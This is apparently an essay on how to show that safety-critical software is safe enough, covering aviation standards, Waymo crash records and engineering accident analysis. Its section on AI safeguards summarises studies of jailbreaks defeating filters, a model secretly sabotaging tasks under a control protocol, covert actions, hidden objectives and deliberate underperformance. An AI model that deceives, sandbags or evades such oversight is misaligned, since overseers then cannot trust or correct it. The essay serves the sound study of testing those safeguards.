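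Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs every second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, Butler and Finelli calculate that it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. In the best-known experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

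An experiment like this can refute independence but can't confirm it for very reliable software. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably produce no joint failures, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should put the chance of another *s* hours without failure at *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of lasting another thousand is only one in two, and the chance of lasting another billion is about one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built software that met the aviation target, nobody would know until it had been in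 use for a very long time.

These limits help explain why software standards prescribe development work rather than a measured failure rate. The committee that wrote an early version of DO-178C tried to set a numerical requirement but gave up because available methods did "not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. British nuclear regulators instead set a limit. Their guidance never credited safety-critical software with a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands, a rate that about 30,000 demands without a failure could support. Designers had to use separate equipment to provide any further safety.

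### Starting from confidence in the software

Certifiers do not start with no opinion, since they have seen how the developers worked. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose that following a standard gives certifiers a reason to believe that software contains no dangerous faults at all. A program without faults never fails, however long it runs. If *P* is the probability that the program is fault-free and *q* is its chance of failing on each flight if it isn't, then

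chance of *n* flights without failure = *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first doesn't depend on *n*. A certifier who is 90% sure that the software is fault-free can therefore be at least 90% sure that it will never fail. That leaves at most a 10% chance of a failure, which happens to be what the aviation target allows for one system over the life of a fleet.

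Test flights then provide some protection in case the software has a fault. Nobody knows *q*, so conservative Bayesian inference uses the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction. Suppose *P* is 90% and the aircraft completes 1,000 test flights without a failure. For the next 1,000 flights, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 1,400 flights, because those failures are rare enough to be missed in testing but common enough to be likely soon afterwards.

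Of 1,000 such programs, 900 would have no faults. About 49 of the other 100 would get through the test flights by luck, and 24 of those would also get through the next 1,000 flights. So 949 programs would pass the tests, and 924 of them (97.4%) would keep working. The table gives the chance of no failures after 1,000 successful test flights.

| Further flights | No prior opinion | 90% sure of no faults | 99% sure of no faults |
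|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 90% | 99% |

Rushby and colleagues add that certifiers initially need enough confidence only for an aircraft type's first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for its whole life. If nothing fails, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. This plausibly explains why aviation certification seems to work, though much of the evidence comes from early flights that already carry passengers.

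Most of the confidence still comes from the 90%, and someone has to justify it. One direct way is to look at earlier programs that followed the same standard. Littlewood and Strigini start with no opinion about a development method and, after it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, put its chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight fault-free programs would justify 90%, and 98 would justify 99%. The rule of three requires more evidence, since it would take about 30 fault-free programs, with no failures among them, to show with 95% confidence that no more than one program in ten has a dangerous fault.

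It is hard to count how many earlier programs have no faults, because a program that has never failed in a million flights may still have a fault that appears once in 100 million. The earlier programs must also resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers for estimates instead, such as how many of 100 programs that met a group of requirements might ever fail because of a particular kind of mistake. This would produce numbers quickly, but certifiers rarely learn whether such guesses are right.

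Even a good count might not show that the standard works. Some of Graydon and Holloway's workshop participants thought the best teams would build safe software without it. If so, the 90% reflects those teams' skill, and a new company can't claim the same figure just by following the standard. The probability also has to account for mistakes in the requirements.

### From 275 million miles to a real record

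Automated driving is the field of AI where researchers have come closest to applying these methods to real harm. In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles of driving it would take to show that automated cars are safe. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that automated cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

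Prior confidence can also shorten the test for driving software, though not in quite the same way as for aircraft. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that driving software relies on imperfect machine learning, so nobody can expect it to be fault-free. An assessor can instead start with some confidence that its failure rate is very low. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how to combine this confidence with test miles, again by assuming the least favourable case that fits the assessor's beliefs.

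Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% confident that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09, and already has some confidence that the car's rate is at most a hundredth of that. In the least favourable case, if this belief is wrong, the car is very slightly worse than human drivers.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate | Miles needed without a death |
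|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is 50% confident beforehand that the vehicle is safe enough saves almost no test driving, while one who is already 95% confident needs no test, because the prior assumes what the test is meant to show. Between these extremes the method reduces the miles required, but a small disagreement about the prior changes that number by tens of millions.

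Waymo (2026), a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. That is nearly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's estimate, which the company must have passed in July at its recent pace.

| Type of crash | Waymo vehicles per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Reduction |
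|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Air bag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, if the benchmark is right.

IIHS ran its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

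No one can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage, although Santoro treats mileage as available for automated cars. IIHS counted 50 crashes of reportable severity for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without mileage neither count can be converted to a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies with the mix for human drivers. Like NHTSA's control crashes, this method needs no mileage, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash less often overall.

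### How to build a human driver for comparison

Waymo has to report contacts so minor that a human driver would simply drive on, while about a third of human injury crashes never reach a police record. A simple comparison of the two sets of reports would therefore be badly misleading. Waymo builds its benchmark in several steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven from the counties where it operates.
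2. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways.
3. It counts vehicles in crashes. Two human drivers who hit each other count as two, because a Waymo car that hits a human driver adds one to Waymo's total and would have added one to the human total.
4. For the injury rate, it corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.
5. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

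The third step matters a great deal because the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure as the benchmark would make an automated fleet look much worse. The correction for unreported injuries matters less. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports some critics' objection that the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking, because the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. Two findings count against this. Emergency braking mainly prevents rear-end crashes, but Waymo's largest reduction was at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes between vehicles when 404 were expected. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25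 million miles, found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers of recent models, only slightly less than the 92% reduction relative to all drivers.

The large reduction in injuries on these city streets looks real, even though a Waymo car on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Air bags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off also fell, by 82%. The results are much weaker evidence about safety on freeways or in snow. They also don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

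### What the record can't yet show about deaths

Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result. At the national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet that was no safer would still have one death or none about 20% of the time. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for cars that drive mostly on city streets.

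The record isn't free of deaths either. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another driver hit him and fled, according to *Data*, a June 2026 article on an Arizona news site. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so a consistent count would include this death. With one death, the distance needed to meet Kalra and Paddock's standard rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

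A 95% reduction in serious crashes probably reduces deaths too, but not necessarily by as much. Antilock brakes, for example, reduced crashes in general much more than fatal ones. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results give a plausible account of how the software could prevent deaths, but they cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have already had.

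Regulators use this evidence less than one might expect. NHTSA's reporting order exists mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, and it sets no crash rate that automated cars must beat. Waymo uses its own safety case to decide whether each version of its software is safe enough, then uses the crash record to check that process afterwards. Researchers are turning RAVE, a checklist for crash-rate comparisons, into an international standard, which could make companies' figures easier to compare.

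The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Proving this by driving would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph, so manufacturers also rely on simulation, track tests and audits. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a goal that cars be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but nobody knows how many miles those drivers travel, so their crash rate per mile can't be calculated.

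### When the software changes

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven with many versions of its software, and strictly speaking, each version starts with no record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires test evidence to come from the same version of the system that the safety claim is about. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair should worry an assessor, because it can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. For some large systems, engineers eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

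If most of the software stays the same, though, discarding the old record would be wasteful. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on reusing evidence after a change. If an assessor has good reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, safe miles from before the change can support a claim about the new version. The paper also describes releasing software in stages, so that a small fleet builds confidence before a larger one is deployed. Both approaches rely on a smaller claim, that the update did not make the software less safe, which a developer may be able to test by running the old and new versions on the same recorded situations.

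Waymo's pooled record is better evidence about how the company decides to release software than about any one release, and it could hide a bad release. If a version drove 1% of the miles and had injury crashes at the human rate, it would have about ten, while a typical version would have two over the same distance. That would add eight crashes to a total of roughly 180, which nobody would notice in the overall rate.

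### Why a clean record proves less for general-purpose models

Developers of large language models can collect trials much faster than carmakers. A model that completes 3 million tasks without a serious failure would have an upper bound of one failure per million tasks, if the conditions behind the rule of three held. One condition is that somebody notices every failure. A car's sensors record a collision, but a developer may never learn that a chatbot's bad medical advice hurt someone. If people detect only a tenth of failures, the bound rises tenfold to one per 100,000 tasks.

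Frequent updates further limit what the record can prove. If a developer replaces its model every month and each version completes a million tasks without a failure, the developer can't use any one version's record to show a failure rate below 3 per million. After five years it will have a record of 60 million tasks without a failure, but at most a million of them will be from the current model. Assuming that a new model is no worse than the last is riskier than assuming the same after a small repair, because a more capable model may be able to do harm that its predecessor couldn't.

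The tasks aren't independent either. Thousands of copies of a model share the same weights, so a request that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others. Shared weights also make a clean record less informative, because a million nearly identical requests test the model in little more than one situation. If 3 million tasks include only 30,000 different situations, the bound is closer to 1 in 10,000 than 1 in a million. Driving has a milder form of this problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that a few isolated failures can allow confidence to keep growing when an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. This is presumably because they suggest that one mile's outcome doesn't determine the next.

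Littlewood and Strigini warned that software's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. Waymo chooses which roads its cars use, and in May 2026 it paused freeway service to improve how they handle construction sites. The developer of a general-purpose model has less control, because users keep finding new uses for it. A model's record of answering questions without failures gives no bound on its failure rate once someone connects it to a company's payment system.

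The most serious difficulty is that attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one request in a billion would make a model give usable instructions for a weapon. Ordinary users might not send one for years, but an attacker can search for it, learn from each refusal and publish what works. The failure rate among ordinary requests is then almost no help in predicting how soon an attack will succeed.

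A developer can still apply the rule of three to attackers by counting people instead of requests. If 30 skilled testers each spend a week attacking a fixed version of a model and all fail, the chance that another tester with similar skill, tools and time would succeed has an upper bound of about 10%. The testers would have to work separately, because 30 people who share the same ideas provide fewer than 30 independent tests. Even a 5% success rate would mean about 50 successful attacks if 1,000 real attackers of similar ability tried.

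## Testing a software standard part by part

Aircraft software fails too rarely for researchers to judge the standard it follows by counting accidents, but they can still test parts of the standard. For example, they can check whether a required kind of testing finds faults, or whether two assessors would accept the same evidence. These questions are narrower than whether the standard makes flying safer, but researchers can answer some of them in weeks or months.

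### What the standards require

RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards, published DO-178C in December 2011. Most of the evidence concerns its predecessor, DO-178B, which has the same structure. Developers must write down what the software should do, at several levels of detail, and review whether each level follows from the one above. They must also test the program against those requirements, measure how much of the code the tests exercised and track every version.

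The standard breaks this work into objectives. How many apply depends on the software's assurance level, a grade of rigour based on how badly a failure could affect the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
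| D | Minor | 26 | No minimum |
| E | None | 0 | No minimum |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but Level A requires someone other than the developer to verify 30 of its objectives, compared with 18 at Level B.

The best-known extra requirement at Level A is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers should deploy only if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or an automatic mode is on. At Level B, testers need one test in which the reversers deploy and one in which they don't. They could pull the lever on the ground and then in the air, with the automatic mode off both times. If the programmer had accidentally written "automatic mode is off" instead of "automatic mode is on", both tests would pass. At Level A, testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. This takes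 at least four tests and would expose the mistake.

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant, in many industries. Unlike DO-178C's levels, its four safety integrity levels (SILs) have target failure rates. For a system that runs continuously, SIL 1 means less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 means less than one per 100 million hours. Higher levels call for more rigorous techniques and more independent checks.

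ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Its levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, and depend on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and whether the driver could keep control. The same injury can therefore lead to a lower level if most drivers could avoid it.

Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, objects that no evidence supports the way these standards assign techniques to levels. Nobody has shown that the extra work for SIL 4 makes failures 1,000 times rarer than at SIL 1. Thomas adds that nobody can demonstrate even the SIL 1 rate, but that seems too strong. By the lecture's figures, 99% confidence would take 460,000 hours without a failure for SIL 1 and 460 million for SIL 4. A hundred copies could together complete the SIL 1 hours in about six months, if the conditions were realistic and nobody changed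 the software.

### The search for evidence

Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, came across more than 250 standards relevant to software. They searched published work for evidence that proper use of a standard improved the software at a reasonable cost, and did a few studies of standards that individual companies used. They found no such evidence for any standard. They were more concerned that most standards were too vague to be tested in this way. A draft of IEC 61508, for example, required that source code be "readable, understandable, and testable".

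Researchers compared software standards with a British standard for pushchairs. All 28 of the pushchair standard's requirements concerned the product itself, and an assessor could check every one objectively. A British defence standard for safety-critical software had 115 requirements, of which 88 concerned the development process and none concerned how the finished software performed in use. The comparison is a little unfair, because a laboratory can test a pushchair's brakes in an afternoon, whereas no affordable test can show that flight software is safe enough. But it explains why researchers have to test so many links between a software standard and safety.

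A lack of evidence that standards work also doesn't prove them ineffective. It would be more informative to test whether software built to a higher level of a standard fails less often. McDermid asked whether risk varies with level in *Software Safety* (2001) and returned to the problem in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014). The grading scheme is invalid if higher levels don't leave less doubt about the software than lower ones. McDermid proposed testing this first by expert review, then by experiments, perhaps with students, and finally with company data. The expert review would show whether the harder studies were worth doing.

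The best-known data come from Britain's Ministry of Defence, which had analysts check military aircraft software after developers had finished it. They used static analysis, which examines code without running it. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) describes results for systems of 3,000 to 300,000 lines, including flight controls, engine controls and anti-skid brakes. The analysts counted anomalies, such as coding errors and departures from the specification.

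| Programming language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| C | 26–167 |
| Ada | 25 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada | 4 |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share holds for each language, a 100,000-line program would have about 25 safety-related anomalies in Ada and four in SPARK. But developers who choose SPARK may be more careful in other ways, and the programs did different jobs. SPARK's own tools also catch some of the errors the analysts were looking for. This is a real advantage, but it may make the language look better than it is at preventing other kinds of error.

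German also found no significant difference in anomaly rates between software built to Level A and Level B of DO-178B. Critics of the standard often cite this result, but it has at least three possible explanations. The extra work at Level A may achieve little, or it may remove faults that static analysis doesn't detect. Level A software may also be harder to write, in which case equal anomaly rates could mean that the extra work succeeded. German gives no counts for the two levels, so readers can't calculate how large a difference the analysis might have missed. A comparison of Level A with Level D would be more informative because their requirements differ much more.

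Daniels (2014, *The Efficacy of DO-178B*) found no public data on defect rates at Level A, on differences between the five levels or on the value of any single objective. Yet more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and investigators had never blamed software failure for the loss of one carrying passengers. Daniels wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software played a central part. Nobody knew why the standard seemed to work, so the worry in 2014 was that companies trying to cut costs might drop an objective that mattered.

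Daniels proposed having one team verify existing open-source software to Level D. A second team would verify the same software to Level C, then do the additional work for Levels B and A. Counting the defects found and hours spent at each step would show what the extra work achieved. With only two teams, a difference between the Level D and Level C results could just reflect a difference in the teams' skill. The count also wouldn't show how many defects both teams had missed.

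The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) also reviewed the evidence. It relied on an earlier account of German's work, so its doubts about Level A are not independent confirmation. It also cited a survey on MC/DC in which 59% of respondents said this testing rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did. Three-quarters said it took a substantial or nearly prohibitive amount of time and money. These opinions are weak evidence about safety. MC/DC might also encourage programmers to write simpler decisions, a benefit that would not show up as errors found.

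The committee had better data on the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of software and other IT products. Microsoft spent about three years and many millions of dollars getting Windows 2000 certified. For its successor, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft added measures such as automated code analysis and a systematic study of possible threats. Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities even before it was certified. Many other things changed between the two versions, and a committee member had worked on the comparison at Microsoft, but the comparison still shows that a certified product can be less secure than an uncertified one from the same company.

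Even perfect data on coding errors would leave out most software-related accidents. The National Research Council cites a study of fatal accidents in which coding errors accounted for only 3% of the failures caused by developers' mistakes. If the same proportion held in aviation, a technique that halved coding errors could have little effect on deaths.

### Planting defects

Controlled experiments can show whether a technique finds defects. Researchers put known defects into a program, randomly assign people to different techniques, and count how many defects each person finds.

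In an experiment published in 1987, Victor Basili and Richard Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs. Each person read one program carefully, tested another against its specification, and tested a third until every statement had run, as DO-178C requires at Level C. The professionals found the most faults by reading and the fewest by trying to run every statement. The Level C requirement can still be useful, because DO-178C uses it to check tests that developers have already based on the software's requirements.

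Planted defects could also fill the gap in Daniels's experiment by providing an estimate of how many genuine defects a team missed. Suppose researchers plant 20 defects, and a team finds 12 of them along with 30 genuine defects. If genuine defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found about 60% of the genuine defects too. The program therefore had about 50 genuine defects, and about 20 remain. If the planted defects were easier to find, more than 20 remain.

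Graydon and Holloway warn that the results of such experiments are hard to apply to real projects. Students are easy to recruit but may not work like professionals, and few volunteers have time to work on a full-scale system. The result may also depend on the particular program. An experiment with small programs can show that a technique misses a whole class of fault, but gives only rough evidence of how many faults the technique would catch in an airliner's software.

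### Whether assessors agree

Another approach is to test a condition the standard depends on, such as agreement between assessors. If two assessors can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, a certificate depends partly on who issued it.

*Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of people involved in approving aircraft software, which received 300 responses. According to the National Research Council, 76% of respondents reported inconsistency between approving authorities, and only 7% thought there was ample guidance. Regulators later added guidance and training. The survey couldn't measure how often assessors would disagree about the same software, because each respondent had different projects in mind.

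A direct test would give two assessors the same documents and ask whether they meet each requirement. The raw share of matching answers can be misleading, because assessors who accept almost everything will mostly agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two assessors each accept 90 of 100 items and give the same answer on 84. They would agree on about 82 by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, is then only 0.11. Each assessor rejects ten items, but only two items are rejected by both. A developer who fixed the ten problems one assessor found could probably still fail with the other for different reasons.

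### Reconstructing the argument

Some standards require developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use and environment. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, give the example of a robot that delivers parts around a factory. The main claim is that the robot is adequately safe. One hazard is a collision with a worker, so a supporting claim is that the robot stops in time, with test results cited as evidence. The case also includes the assumption that workers won't move faster than 20 mph. A reviewer can challenge the tests, the assumption or the list of hazards.

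ISO 26262 requires a safety case and DO-178C asks for a summary of the work done, but every software standard implies some argument for why its requirements are enough. Graydon and Kelly's method makes this argument explicit so that reviewers can criticise it. An analyst starts with the conclusion users want to draw, such as that a certified product is secure, then lists the evidence the standard requires and works out what each piece is meant to show. The analyst next looks for vague terms, hidden assumptions and missing evidence, and finally rereads the standard to discard any problems that came from misreading it.

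Graydon and Kelly tried this on the Common Criteria and found 173 possible problems. They discarded 52 as their own errors. Of the remaining 121, 60 involved missing or inadequate evidence. At some levels, for example, developers had to show that the product could be built from the source code the evaluators had examined, but they didn't have to provide complete evidence that it had been. An evaluator might therefore approve source code that wasn't used to build the product customers received.

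One researcher found these problems in several weeks, even though the Common Criteria had already been through several rounds of review and revision. But the researcher was not a security expert, and another analyst might have found different ones. The method also can't show how much any gap matters. The Windows comparison suggests that certified products have serious weaknesses, but it can't show which gap in the standard is responsible.

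*Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015) reconstructs the implicit argument in DO-178C. The committee that wrote the standard had published short reasons for some objectives but no overall argument. A reconstruction would help with the problem that worried Daniels, because a company could see which claims depend on an objective before deciding whether to drop it.

### When parts work only together

The main objection to testing a standard in parts is that the parts may work only in combination. Version control, for example, finds no faults by itself, so an experiment on it alone would show no benefit. But without it, engineers might test one version of the software and install another, which would make the test results worthless.

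Parts can also overlap. Suppose that code review finds 60% of faults and testing also finds 60%. Together they find 60% if both catch the same faults, 84% if their successes are independent, and 100% if one catches everything the other misses. Measuring each method in a separate experiment couldn't show which case holds.

Researchers can respond by testing combinations of techniques. Two techniques require four groups: one using neither, one using both, and one for each technique alone. Each added technique doubles the number of groups, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A design with fewer groups starts with everything in place and removes one part at a time. This would reveal the value of version control, but two overlapping techniques could both look useless, because either can do the other's job. Researchers would then have to remove both at once to measure their combined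 effect.

Even this cheaper design would be extremely expensive for aircraft software, because Level A has 71 objectives and each group would need to spend months or years building the same software from scratch. So the objection is much stronger in practice than in principle. Tests of individual parts can still reveal useless techniques and inconsistent assessors, but their results can't be added up to show how effective DO-178C is as a whole.

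### Switching AI safeguards on and off

AI developers can run much better experiments on many of their safeguards. They can give a model a thousand tasks, turn on a filter and rerun the tasks within hours. Everything else, including the model's weights, stays the same.

Using the same tasks with and without the safeguard also makes the result more precise. Suppose a model misbehaves on 100 of 1,000 tasks without the safeguard and on 60 with it. It misbehaves on 50 tasks both times, on another 50 only without the safeguard, and on ten only with it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 25 to 55 tasks. With a different thousand tasks each time, the interval would run from 16 to 64. Since models can respond differently to the same request, developers should also run each task several times.

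*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, reports an experiment of this kind. They sent 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain dangerous information to an older Claude model. It gave harmful answers to 86% of them without added filters and 4.4% with filters on its inputs and outputs. The filters also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by about 24%. Critics of DO-178C have wanted figures like these, showing both benefits and drawbacks, for decades.

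The 95% applies only to those 10,000 attempts. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version of the system in February 2025, 339 people took part and four got past all eight levels of the challenge. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in 12 published defences. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of them. A standard that requires developers to test their safeguards should therefore specify how hard the testers must try and whether they know how the safeguard works.

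Safeguards on AI agents can be tested in the same way. *Ctrl-Z* (Bhatt, Rushing and colleagues, 2025) had a model carry out computing tasks while secretly trying to cause harm. When an action looked suspicious, the safeguard prompted the model for alternatives before deciding whether to continue. This reduced the success rate of attacks from 58% to 7% and lowered the model's performance on harmless tasks by about 5%.

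The effect of training is harder to isolate because training can change more than the behaviour it targets. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a version of the o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from its users. In their 2025 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition caused part of the improvement.

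Developers can also test combinations of safeguards. Three safeguards can be switched on or off in eight combinations and ten in 1,024, so running 1,000 tasks on every combination of ten would take about a million runs. That is expensive, but far cheaper than rebuilding an aircraft's software for each combination. These tests matter because AI safeguards often fail together. In *STACK* (2025), researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI and elsewhere built a system with several layers of filtering that stopped every attack in their initial test, but an attack designed to defeat the layers one after another succeeded 71% of the time.

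A developer can improve a combination after finding such a weakness. Anthropic's earlier filters could miss an exchange whose harmful meaning was clear only when the user's request and the model's answer were read together. Testing each filter alone would have been unlikely to reveal this. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer system that considers the request and the answer together.

### Whether reviewers can judge an AI safety case

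Many requirements in AI standards can't be added and removed so easily for an experiment. For example, a developer can't briefly apply a risk policy to half its managers and compare the results. Standards that rely on safety cases also depend on reviewers' ability to recognise a bad argument.

A National Academies report recommended putting the burden of proof on software developers, as safety cases do. It also said that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as writing it. This limit is useful for regulators, but it gives reviewers much less time than the developer had. Scoring a case numerically doesn't remove the need for judgement. Rushby (2017) recounts that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They could make every method give implausible results by altering its inventors' own examples.

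There seems to be no widely known published experiment in which researchers plant flaws in an AI safety case and count how many reviewers find them. In the closest experiments, researchers plant flaws in the models themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This suggests that reviewers' access matters, though with only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the difference.

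The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test in 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability in certain situations, and another team tried to identify which ones but couldn't do so reliably. One method restored the full ability of the underperforming models, but it also improved some honest ones, so an investigator might have wrongly flagged them. An experiment on reviewers should likewise include both sound and flawed cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted flaw.

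Real reviews can supply some evidence in the meantime. In October 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. A regulator that recorded only the verdict would count this as complete agreement. To learn whether reviewers can judge safety cases, the regulator would need to have several reviewers assess the same case independently, and to record which claims each one accepted.

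## When a system that met the standard fails

Researchers who test a standard part by part can only look for weaknesses that somebody already suspects, but an accident sometimes exposes one that nobody had thought of. A single accident can refute a standard if the failed system conformed to it and the standard implied that conforming systems would very rarely or never fail that way. If the system didn't conform, its failure is weak evidence of whether the requirements work, though it may show that they are hard to follow or enforce.

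Using an accident in this way takes six steps:

1. Establish what happened, from wreckage, logs and witnesses.
2. Establish whether the system conformed to the standard when it failed.
3. Find the requirement or assumption that was wrong or missing.
4. Test that explanation, ideally by reproducing the failure and then preventing it.
5. Revise the standard.
6. Check whether systems built to the revised standard do better.

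The fourth step is tempting to skip because an explanation that fits one accident usually sounds convincing. After the 1994 Los Angeles earthquake, laboratory tests showed that the most convenient explanation was incomplete and that some of the first repairs didn't work.

### Steel frames in the Northridge earthquake

The magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck the Northridge district on 17 January 1994. Engineers had considered welded steel frames among the safest structures in an earthquake because steel can bend a long way before it breaks. The beams were supposed to bend permanently near their ends and absorb the earthquake's energy while the joints between beams and columns held. Instead, joints cracked in more than 100 buildings, some of them new, often after hardly any bending. Fireproofing and wall panels hid most of the cracks, so many owners learned of them only when inspectors uncovered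 the joints.

It was fairly easy to establish that the joints broadly met the standard, because the building code used in the western United States had prescribed their design since 1988. Builders welded the beam's top and bottom plates to the column and bolted the vertical plate between them. But inspectors also found careless welding, so the builders might have been at fault rather than the code.

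An association of structural engineers, a research council and a group of California universities formed the SAC Joint Venture, funded by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, to find out why the joints had cracked. Laboratories built full-size copies of the old joint by the usual methods and pushed the beams back and forth. Many copies cracked early, much as the real joints had, so careless work couldn't be the whole explanation.

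The tests pointed to several causes. The usual weld metal was brittle, and a steel bar that welders left in place under the weld created a notch where a crack could start. The size of the beam also mattered. Much of the evidence for the joint came from tests around 1970 on beams 18 to 24 inches deep, but designers later used the same joint on beams 36 inches deep. Guidance for assessing old buildings now estimates how far such a joint can bend permanently before it fails:

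rotation in radians = 0.051 − 0.0013 × beam depth in inches

This gives 0.020 radians, or a little over one degree, for a 24-inch beam and 0.004 radians, a fifth as much, for a 36-inch beam. The early tests may have been good, but they didn't cover the buildings that relied on them.

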